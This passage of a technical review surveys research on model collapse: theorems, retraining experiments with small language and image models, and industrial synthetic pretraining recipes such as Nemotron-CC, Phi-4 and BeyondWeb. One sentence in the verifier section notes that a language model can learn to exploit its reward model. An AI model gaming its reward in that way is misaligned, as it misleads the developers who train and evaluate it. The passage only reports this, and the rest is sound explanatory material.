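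C × √(log(4d/δ)/n),

where d is the number of parameters and C depends on the family of models. The number of generations does not appear in this bound. It matters only for how large n must be, and there its effect is small. Going from a thousand generations to a million raises the required n by less than a factor of 16. The proof relies on the same series as the regression result, since the noise from batch t moves the parameters by about 1/t and its variance therefore counts for 1/t².

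Smoothness here means, roughly, that a small change in the parameters can cause only a small change in the probabilities. The theorem also requires that different parameters give different distributions and that the data carry information about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. This seems optimistic for the last two conditions, because a large network usually has many parameter settings that behave identically. The constants are also unknown, so it is impossible to say how many samples a real language model would need.

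Their counterexamples show that keeping the real data is not enough by itself to prevent collapse. In one, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter α that moves a little probability to a region between 2 and 3, and its true value is zero. Half of the moved probability is spread evenly over the region, and the other half forms a spike that becomes extremely narrow as α grows. The model can place the spike anywhere in the region.

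The first fit is excellent. The largest of n samples falls slightly short of 1, so the estimate of α is about 1/(2n), which puts a total probability of around 1/(4n) in the distant region. But when this model generates n samples, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one lands there. If one does, the maximum likelihood fit can make that sample enormously probable by centering the spike on it and increasing α until the spike is narrow enough. The second model is then far from the truth, even though its training set still contains all the original data.

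This construction uses a different family of models for each sample size. Barzilai and Shamir also found a single family in which collapse eventually happens for every sample size n. The number of generations before collapse grows with n, but it can grow as slowly as log log n, which is still below 4 for a trillion samples. They accept that both examples are artificial and doubt that a smooth family could behave this way. Still, the examples show that accumulation does not always prevent collapse, even when a model can learn well from real data.

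### Models that learn from one another

A model trained on web data learns from the output of many other models as well as its own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that trains on it. Sources of natural data and models that have stopped training count as stable. In every round, the other models retrain on new data from the sources that point to them.

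Whether a model collapses depends only on the arrows, which show where each model's training data comes from. A model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and so does every model that trains on its output, directly or through others. The result covers linear regression and, for very large samples, a broad class of other statistical methods. It assumes that every arrow carries at least a fixed minimum share of the receiving model's data.

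A student that trains entirely on a fixed teacher's output is therefore safe from collapse, even without natural data. But a model that trains mostly on natural data can still collapse if the rest of its data comes from a group of models that learn only from one another. Adding a single training source can make a stable system collapse. In one example, four models train on the output of a fifth that has stopped training. If the fifth starts learning from one of its students, it becomes unstable and all five collapse.

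These conclusions apply to training that continues forever, and the damage may take a long time to become noticeable. Suppose that the squared error of an isolated group grows by a tenth of the noise variance per generation, as in the replacement example above. After 1,000 generations, it is 100 times the noise variance. A model that takes 1% of its data from the group inherits about 1% of the group's error. When squared, that is a ten-thousandth of the group's squared error, or only a hundredth of the noise variance. A stable source can also be inaccurate, since a fixed teacher passes on its mistakes forever even though they don't grow.

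### How much real data is enough

*Strong Model Collapse*, a 2025 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and co-workers, finds that even a small amount of synthetic data can significantly harm performance, which seems to contradict these reassuring results. Barzilai and Shamir point out that its setting is different. The model trains once, with no loop, on a mixture of real data and data labelled by a different, inaccurate linear model.

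A simple average shows how a small share of such data can undo much of the benefit of a larger dataset. Suppose that 1% of the samples come from a source whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. This shifts the overall average by 0.01 standard deviations, however many samples there are, and so adds 0.0001 to the squared error. With 100 samples, that is negligible next to the squared sampling error of 0.01. At 10,000 samples the two are equal, and at a million the total squared error is about 100 times what clean data would give.

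Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask only whether the error grows without limit. When regression models are trained on accumulated data, their error barely changes between the tenth and the hundredth generation, while the error of a model trained on the same amount of clean data falls to about a tenth of its earlier value. The accumulating model's error therefore rises from 17 times that of the clean-data model to about 180 times, and the ratio keeps growing. This counts as collapse under a definition that compares models with clean data.

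Even when both sides agree on a comparison, their assumptions differ. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, incoming real data correct the model that produces the synthetic data, so its output improves. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic source stays wrong. Old AI-written pages on the web are more like the second case, because nobody corrects them when better models appear, but new pages may be closer to the first. It is therefore hard to tell from theory alone which result better describes a web crawl.

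Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, raise a different objection, to how earlier guarantees measured distance. Their model chooses among a fixed number of possible outputs, and each round adds human and synthetic examples to the training pool in a constant ratio. An earlier analysis of this loop had shown that enough human data keep the model within a certain straight-line distance of a stable distribution. This guarantee is weak when there are many possible outputs, because even distributions with no outputs in common can be a short distance apart. For example, if two distributions over 10,000 outputs are each spread evenly over a different half, the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02.

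Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap and would be at its maximum for this pair. The amount of human data needed to guarantee stability then rises steeply with the number of possible outputs. For 1,000 equally likely outputs, sampled without changing the temperature and learned without error, the theorem guarantees stability only with more than two million human examples per synthetic one.

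The paper concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, but its theorem gives only a sufficient condition and doesn't show that less would fail. In the example just given, the paper's equation for the loop moves steadily towards the human distribution with any positive share of human data, so the enormous threshold comes from the method of proof.

The equation is more informative about two complications that Turgeman and Tirer leave out. One is training error that never goes away. If sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a small share of human data can multiply this error by up to the ratio of synthetic to human examples. With 100 synthetic examples for every human one, the error could become 100 times larger.

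The rule that any constant share of real data is enough to prevent collapse no longer holds when developers sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs even more likely. For two equally common outputs, the balance stays stable only if the ratio of human to synthetic examples is above 1/temperature − 1. At a temperature of 0.8, that means more than one human example for every four synthetic ones. With less human data, any slight imbalance grows from round to round.

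### What a verifier adds

A verifier can supply outside information without new human text, as the answer key did when R1-Zero trained on its own attempts. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 54 right and 4 wrong pass, so the training data is 93% accurate. If the next model's answers are also 93% right and the verifier filters them too, the accuracy of the training data rises to about 99%.

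The improvement depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, here 9 to 1. A verifier that passes right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, however strict it is. One that passes right answers even slightly more often can help a great deal over several generations. This fits two papers from 2025, *Beyond Model Collapse* by Yunzhen Feng and co-workers and *Escaping Collapse* by Kareem Amin and co-workers. Barzilai and Shamir say both papers find that even minimal feedback from the truth can substantially reduce the risk of collapse.

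But this arithmetic holds only if the verifier's mistakes are random. Marchi and colleagues warn that filtering may only delay degradation, and that it relies heavily on the quality of the verifier. Suppose the verifier can't detect the errors in 4 of the 40 wrong answers, so those 4 pass as often as right answers do. Repeated filtering removes the other 36 but leaves the ratio of 60 right answers to 4 wrong ones unchanged, so accuracy never gets above 94%.

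The outcome is worse if the verifier passes mistaken answers more often than right ones, perhaps because the mistaken answers sound more confident. If it passes 99% of mistaken answers and 90% of right ones, the ratio of mistaken to right answers grows by a tenth each generation, and mistaken answers outnumber right ones after 29 generations. A reward model can fail in this way when a language model learns to exploit it, a problem that led DeepSeek to limit its use of reward models.

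Even a perfect verifier preserves only the properties it checks. If a problem has two correct solutions, the verifier accepts both and does not keep their proportions stable. The proportions drift from one generation to the next, as they would without a verifier, and in a long enough loop one solution disappears even though every answer remains correct.

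## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

Researchers have also run the training loop on real neural networks, usually for five to fifteen generations. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that were small even then. Their results depend heavily on the method used to sample each model's outputs and on whether the next model is still trained on the original data.

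### Wikipedia text and beam search

The jackrabbit text came from an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered the model's perplexity on the articles from 115 to 34. The researchers then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed a dataset as large as the original, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on it. They ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

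In runs that kept none of the original text, later generations did 20 to 28 points worse on real Wikipedia passages, with a perplexity between about 54 and 62. That is a large loss, but they still did much better than the model without any fine-tuning, which had a perplexity of 115. In runs that included a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the models became only slightly worse. However, these runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

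The models wrote their continuations by five-way beam search. At each step, this method tries ways of extending the five most probable partial texts and keeps the five most probable results. At the end, it returns the most probable text it has found. Suppose a passage continues one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time. A model that had learned this perfectly would write the second continuation 40% of the time if it sampled at random, but with beam search it would always write the first, and the next model would never see the second. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) also point out in *ForTIFAI* that even a perfect model would over-represent common patterns if it generated text this way.

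Beam search therefore adds a systematic loss to the random loss in the theorems, which mostly assume that each model samples at random from its own distribution. The experiment shows that a loop with beam search degrades within a few generations, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly a loop with random sampling would degrade.

The synthetic text also contained many repeated phrases. To test whether repetition was causing the damage, Shumailov and colleagues penalised the models for repeating themselves. The models then chose less probable wording to avoid repeats, perplexity doubled, and successive models degraded at least as much as before. Repetition is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test doesn't show how much of the damage came from beam search.

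The researchers also used the first fine-tuned model to calculate how probable later generations' text was. A growing share of this text was highly probable under the first model, but some was so improbable that the first model would never have produced it. Later models were producing common patterns more often while also adding their own errors.

### Image generators that keep quality and lose variety

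In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of loop on image generators, including the StyleGAN2 run whose error doubled and then levelled off. "MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained each generation from scratch. They measured quality by precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and variety by recall, which is roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model generates.

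When each model trained only on its predecessor's images, both measures fell. Faces from StyleGAN2 developed a cross-hatched pattern that became stronger with each generation. Handwritten digits from a diffusion model were illegible by the tenth generation.

Most image generators have a setting that produces cleaner images by staying closer to typical examples. With this setting on, quality stayed steady or improved, but variety fell faster. The digits remained legible, so someone who looked at the images one at a time would have found nothing wrong, but by the tenth generation the model was producing little more than one version of each digit.

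If such a setting multiplies the variance of a bell curve by 0.8 in each generation, only about 11% of the variance remains after ten generations. In the earlier example with 101 random samples per generation, a typical run would need about 22 generations to lose the 20% of its variance that this setting removes in one.

In the second kind of loop, each model trained on the full set of original photographs as well as synthetic ones. Quality and variety still fell, but more slowly. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real images can only delay the decline. That conclusion goes further than their StyleGAN2 results, which cover only a few generations and end with the error levelling off.

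The third kind of loop added new real images in every generation. With 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones each time, the diffusion model's error settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 real digits or 3,000. In simulations with bell curves, adding a moderate amount of synthetic data gave better results than using the fresh real data alone, because the synthetic data carried information from earlier real data that the loop had discarded. A developer who had kept the earlier data would presumably gain less from the synthetic data. If the sampling favoured typical outputs, too much synthetic data made the results worse, and the loop could use less of it without harm as that preference grew stronger.

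### Replacing, accumulating and fixed budgets

Gerstgrasser and colleagues directly compared the effects of replacing and accumulating training data. They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of kindergarten-level stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. They trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

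When new stories replaced old ones, the error on held-out stories rose for every model size and sampling temperature. It rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, as expected if low-temperature sampling removes rare material. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing nonwords such as "possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones instead, the error stayed level or fell.

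An accumulating run also gets more data and more training steps in each generation, which could explain its advantage. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on purely synthetic collections that grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories did help.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment is itself synthetic. The comparison is still valid because it measures how far each loop moves from its starting point. But simple stories from two related models contain few unusual facts or styles that a loop could lose, so the experiment can't show how well accumulation preserves the rare parts of human writing.

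Results for other kinds of data were less uniform. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules and ran the loop for eight generations. When synthetic shapes replaced the earlier data, the error jumped in the first generation trained on them and then changed little. When synthetic shapes were added to the earlier data, the error stayed roughly constant.

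For faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short code and learn to rebuild it. When new outputs replaced the earlier data, the models eventually produced nearly the same face every time. When the data accumulated instead, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces kept broad differences, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which a different image generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated. They could not explain why those results differed from their own.

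Accumulation also means that each new model takes more computing power to train, because the dataset keeps growing. Joshua Kazdan and co-workers therefore studied a fixed budget in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), where data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (2026), Vu, Reeves and Wenger consider this the most realistic of the three rules, since developers reuse old data but have limited computing power.

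Under a fixed budget, original data become scarce in each training set even though nobody deletes them. If every generation adds as much data as the first, the original data make up about 10% of the tenth model's training set and 1% of the hundredth's. The consequences are milder than under replacement, at least in simple cases. For estimates of an average when the spread is known, the expected squared error levels off at about 2.9 times that of the first estimate, compared with 1.64 times without the budget.

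### Models that train on one another's output

Vu and colleagues used a version of the fixed budget to study models that share their outputs. They fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on science questions and another on school mathematics problems, and gave both copies text from the same collection of books. In each of 15 generations, both models added new text to a common pool, and each then trained on 12,500 examples. A constant share of these examples came from the pool and the rest from the model's original human data, whereas in Kazdan's design the share of human data shrank over time.

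The table gives each model's prediction error at the start and after 15 generations. An increase of 0.7 means that perplexity has doubled. The last two rows show how similar the two models' answers are when converted into lists of numbers, with 1 as the maximum.

| | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
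| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity of answers, science | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity of answers, mathematics | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

When half the data were synthetic, each model learned a good deal about the other's subject and lost almost nothing in its own. Neither saw the other's human data, so they learned this from the synthetic text. When all the data were synthetic, they still learned from each other, but the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics. Vu and colleagues found a similar pattern with three models and with two other base models.

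The models' answers also became more alike, which Vu and colleagues treat as a risk. Some of this similarity is probably harmless, since two models that can both solve a problem tend to give similar answers. The similarity is more worrying in the all-synthetic run, where answers to mathematics problems became more alike while one of the models got worse at them.

The set-up also makes it easier for the models to learn from each other's output. They wrote their synthetic text in response to prompts from the two specialised datasets, so the pool was full of science questions and mathematics problems. A web crawl would contain a smaller share of the material each model lacked.

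### How the language narrows

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, because average error is a poor guide to it. They fine-tuned Meta's OPT-350M to write news summaries, scientific abstracts, and stories. For each task, they fine-tuned the first model on human-written texts. They then fine-tuned five more models in sequence, each starting from the original OPT-350M and using only texts generated by the previous model.

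The table shows three of their measures, all as percentages. Wording is the share of three-word sequences in a sample that are distinct. Sentence structure is the average difference between the sentences' grammatical structures, and meaning is the average difference between numerical representations of the sentences' content.

| | Human texts | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
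| News summaries: sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries: meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts: wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts: sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts: meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories: wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Stories: sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories: meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The wording became less varied in all three tasks, while the variety of meaning hardly changed. Guo and colleagues also report that the texts became less coherent from one sentence to the next, so some of the variety in meaning may come from sentences that don't belong together.

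The abstracts show how retraining can exaggerate a common feature. Real abstracts in this field often end with a link to code or data. After a few generations, the model was adding one link after another, and links took up much of the text in one fifth-generation example.

Much of the loss came before any model trained on synthetic text. Variety of wording in the stories fell from 70.6 to 44.2 with the first model, which was trained only on human-written text, and then to 38.6 over the next five generations. The limits of a small model and the sampling settings therefore reduced variety more than retraining on model output did.

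Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines fastest in creative tasks such as storytelling. Their figures support this for sentence structure but not for wording. Between the first and sixth models, variety of wording fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. The researchers also sampled more cautiously for summaries and abstracts than for stories, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the sampling.

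Guo and colleagues ran two further tests on stories that are relevant to what developers do in practice. In the first, they used a classifier to discard the 20% of synthetic texts that looked least grammatical, and variety then declined much faster, probably because such a filter tends to keep ordinary sentences. In the second, they added unused human stories in each generation, which helped only slightly. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, a small share of real text seemed to prevent most of the rise in perplexity. Real data may protect average performance better than variety, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

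### A remedy that skips confident predictions

*ForTIFAI* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) proposes training models with a modified loss function called truncated cross-entropy. Normally, a language model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Truncated cross-entropy sets this loss to zero when the probability is above a threshold, usually 0.9, so the model learns nothing from tokens it already predicts confidently. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues had found that models give higher probabilities to their own text than to unseen text, so skipping high-probability tokens should weaken the influence of synthetic text without anyone having to identify it.

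The researchers tested this on Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B. In each of six stages, the current model rewrote all the data from the previous stage, and the researchers added the same amount of new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. To measure knowledge, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the true continuation of a passage than to a false one. Guessing would score 50%, and they counted a score below 75% on the oldest data as failure. Llama with ordinary training failed between the first and second rewriting, while the version trained with truncated cross-entropy lasted for about three rewritings. They describe this as tolerating 2.3 times as much synthetic data, although the preprint's conclusion gives a factor of 1.7.

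The broader results are less impressive, because the remedy did not slow the decline in Llama's average score across tests of grammar, common sense and knowledge. With the remedy, the average fell 6.7 points, from 67.8% before any synthetic data entered training to 61.1% after the last stage on Wikipedia text. Without it, the average fell 6.5 points, from 65.9% to 59.4%. Gemma's averages show the same pattern. On the knowledge test, however, Llama's advantage with the remedy grew from 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the remedy may slow the loss of facts in particular.

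Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, independently tested the remedy and examined the confidence it is meant to control. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But after they adjusted its initial confidence to match its accuracy, its confidence rose over the five rounds to about five percentage points above its accuracy. Among the 20% of answers in which it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

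A model doesn't have to become more confident when it trains on its own output. Suppose it gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. It generates the first answer more often, but each copy changes the model less because that answer already had a higher probability. In suitable units, each copy of the first answer pushes the model 0.3 towards that answer, and each copy of the second pushes it 0.7 the other way. These effects cancel on average because 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7, leaving only random drift, as in the theorems.

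Sumit and colleagues found that they had upset this balance by training twice on each answer, which caused most of the effect, and by excluding the least likely tokens when sampling. Both practices are common. Together, they reduced the randomness of the model's answers by 60% over four rounds. In a single run where the researchers trained only once on each answer and sampled from all tokens, the randomness stayed level.

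This probably explains part of the damage in the older text experiments. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes over each dataset and excluded unlikely words, while Shumailov and colleagues trained for five or ten passes over text generated by beam search.

Truncated cross-entropy kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy in Sumit and colleagues' test, but so did making only one pass through the data. Replacing half of the synthetic answers with correct reference answers, which should supply the most outside information, left the model underconfident by 19 percentage points. A simple adjustment to its confidence after training largely corrected this. Accuracy had hardly fallen without these changes, and none of them affected it much.

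### Small models, short loops and no check on accuracy

Sumit and colleagues repeated part of their test on a model with 8 billion parameters, but no other language model in these experiments has more than 3 billion. Weak models make more mistakes for their successors to learn, so the early experiments may exaggerate how fast a stronger model would degrade, though it is hard to say by how much. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern at every size they tried, but their largest language model had only 125 million parameters. Vu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model lost less of its mathematical ability on purely synthetic data than the smaller one in the table, but it went through only eight generations.

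Fine-tuning may hide some of the damage. Guo and colleagues started every generation from the same pretrained model, which had already gained its general knowledge from a large amount of human text and didn't have to relearn it from synthetic text. If developers pretrained every generation from scratch on synthetic text alone, each model would have to learn everything from that text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did train from scratch, but on children's stories, which contain little knowledge that could be lost.

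The small number of generations matters less for practical forecasts, since ten generations of a commercial model would take years, than for claims that collapse is "inevitable" or that accumulating data "avoids" it, because an error that grows very slowly can look flat over five or ten rounds. The evidence that accumulation keeps the error bounded forever comes from the theorems, which cover much simpler models.

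None of these experiments checked whether the synthetic data were correct. Guo and colleagues selected texts by grammar, which reduced variety. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept the half of the answers that the model was most confident about, and overconfidence became worse than when they kept a random half. Developers who filter mainly for polished or confident text could therefore lose variety faster than if they didn't filter at all.

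## Synthetic data in large training runs

Developers who use synthetic data on purpose typically have a model trained largely on human writing produce text from real documents or questions, then discard some of the output and mix the rest with web pages. They rarely run a closed loop. Using synthetic data this way usually raises benchmark scores, but its effect on rare knowledge is less certain because few developers measure it.

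### The main recipes

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) describes how the chip maker Nvidia produced 1.9 trillion tokens by rephrasing real web pages. Classifiers first sorted crawled pages by quality. A 12-billion-parameter model then rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise, and turned the best ones into question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts. The researchers cut long pages into segments because the model dropped more detail as its input grew. They removed incomplete and very short outputs, but did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals.

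A model rephrasing a page takes the content from that page, but a model generating textbook-style text is given much less outside information, often only a topic. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the report on Microsoft's small model phi-1.5, describes roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text generated from 20,000 chosen topics. The only human-written material in phi-1.5's training data was 6 billion tokens of code. The facts in such generated textbooks come from the generator's own training, so anything it learned badly will be missing or wrong.

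A developer can also collect problems and generate checked answers. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, explain how Microsoft did this for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. They had a model answer each question several times, and discarded the question as too easy if all the answers agreed, or as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct. They checked generated code by running tests on it.

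Running code supplies outside information, but a majority vote mostly reinforces the answer the model already tends to give. Suppose a model votes five times between a right and a wrong answer. If each vote has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if that chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Abdin and colleagues found the human-written questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

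Distillation gives the student what its teacher learned from data and feedback that the student never had. The student can still outperform its teacher. Phi-4 scored 80.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while its teacher, GPT-4o, scored 74.6%. Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. This is plausible because selecting answers and using human sources add information that a single attempt by the teacher lacks. Most of the other recipes also involve some distillation and may pass on the teacher's hidden traits.

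Recent corpora combine several types of synthetic data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10.6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, whose code portion includes generated tests, code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages. Mellum2's developers found synthetic code a useful complement to real code, particularly for smaller models.

### A controlled test with over 1,000 models

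Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, ran the broadest controlled comparison, published as *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens each. Their natural data was English text, not filtered for quality, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced three kinds of synthetic text: Wikipedia-style rewrites of web pages, question-and-answer rewrites, and textbooks. To write a textbook, the model read a web page, outlined ten chapters, and then wrote each chapter from the outline without seeing the page again. Each kind of text made up a third, two-thirds or all of a model's training data. The researchers measured how well the models trained on this data predicted other English text, including research abstracts, court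 opinions, books and film subtitles.

| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No better, and projected to be worse for larger models |
| One-third rephrased text | Reaches the same error 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Two-thirds rephrased text | Similar to one-third, but slightly worse than one-third for larger models |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
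| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |

In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was around 30%. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. These figures are approximate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

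Kang and colleagues conclude that training on rephrased text showed no sign of model collapse, while training on mixtures containing model-written textbooks showed the pattern predicted in papers on collapse. Collapse here means performing worse than a model trained on real data alone. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model rephrasing text receives a new page each time, with whatever rare names and facts it contains, while a model writing a textbook receives only an outline and must supply the rest from what it learned in training. The researchers used the same cautious sampling settings for both, so sampling cannot explain the difference.

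However, they did not test this explanation directly. Textbooks also differ in style from most of the test material, which could raise the error even if no knowledge were missing. The timing also fits the theory poorly. In *A Tale of Tails*, synthetic data help at first and later hold a model back, whereas the one-third textbook mixture started out behind web text and later overtook it. The result therefore suggests that text written from memory is worse training material, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism in the theorems was responsible.

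The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl, and Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the test texts. The mixtures still produced better models, so cleaner writing can outweigh some loss of variety, at least in average error. The gain might be smaller against a baseline of filtered web pages, since filtering also removes noise.

Kang and colleagues fitted curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the results at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. Their much longer-range forecasts are hard to trust. For unlimited data and model size, the curves predict that even textbooks alone would beat web text, but textbooks did notably worse in the actual runs.

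### What developers find in their own tests

Su and colleagues at Nvidia tested rewritten pages by training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Replacing low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that the slight drops they saw on some tests may come from misinformation introduced by rewriting. In another pair of runs, the baseline repeated its high-quality pages eight times, and replacing four of those repetitions with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7.

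DatologyAI reports much larger gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). A model with 8 billion parameters needed 23 billion tokens to match the average score of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, which is a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up over Nvidia's synthetic data was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI sells the data-curation system that produced these results. It rewrote pages it had already selected for quality, so the comparison with RedPajama combines the effects of selection and rewriting.

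A smaller test in *BeyondWeb* gives better evidence about why synthetic text helps. Models that saw 10 billion tokens of good web text twice averaged 45.5%. When plain summaries of the same pages replaced the second pass, the average rose to 46.7%. Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a much larger model, gave 47.1%, and DatologyAI's own recipe gave 50.4%. Summarizing real pages therefore gave most of the gain from Cosmopedia but only about a quarter of the gain from DatologyAI's recipe.

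In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many recipes for synthetic pretraining data under the same conditions, mainly by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. Most of them work at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, and they used the study to design their own dataset. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials or FAQs gave higher average scores than DCLM, the best filtered web dataset they tested. For all four formats, an equal mix of synthetic and web text scored higher than synthetic text alone. The difference was tiny for mathematics problems but large for tutorials, which averaged 14.3 with web text and 12.3 without it.

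Niklaus and colleagues found that the best share of synthetic text was 60% to 80%, at least twice what Kang and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups measured performance. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predicted ordinary writing, which is similar to web pages. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of questions, which are similar to question-and-answer rewrites, and they warn against confusing good training data with a good match to the test format. Their table format raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of an everyday situation, the score was 7.7 with the table format and 9.3 with web text.

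The choice of baseline can reverse a result. *It's All Training* reports that a model trained on SYNTH beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points. Niklaus and colleagues found that SYNTH averaged 10.0 and DCLM 13.8. Their runs were short, and SYNTH's question-heavy format may have suited its makers' tests better. Both results can be right, but neither shows that SYNTH is better or worse than web text in general.

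Both controlled studies found that very large generators are unnecessary. Kang and colleagues got better rewrites from a model with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion was no better overall, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were less useful. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit from using generators larger than about one billion parameters for most formats.

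### Rare facts, languages and styles

Microsoft's tests show how benchmark gains can hide a loss of factual knowledge. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone and compared it with Phi-3, an earlier model also trained on ordinary web pages. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on a programming test and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When direct rewrites of web pages made up half of the data, the TriviaQA gap was 7.7 points. The models differed in other ways too, so web pages may not account for the whole gap.

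The Phi-4 team responded by keeping web text in the final mixture. Ordinary web pages supplied 15% of the training tokens, rewritten web pages another 15%, and other synthetic data 40%. The rest came from code, books and other acquired sources. Some mixtures with more synthetic data had scored slightly better on average, but worse on TriviaQA.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0 and Phi-3 scored 7.6. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, and it increasingly did so. The untuned base model guessed more and scored higher under the test's scoring method, so Phi-4's lower score does not show that it knew fewer facts.

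Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, measured the percentage of source facts that appeared in the synthetic text itself. They work at the Chinese company Tencent and were testing their own method, also called AFCS, which extracts individual facts from Wikipedia articles and then generates text that must state them. They compared it with the prompts from Nemotron-CC and an older method called WRAP, which rewrites passages in four styles. Both let the rewriting model choose which facts to include. The table shows the percentages.

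| Source facts | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with 1–19 facts | 82.2 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
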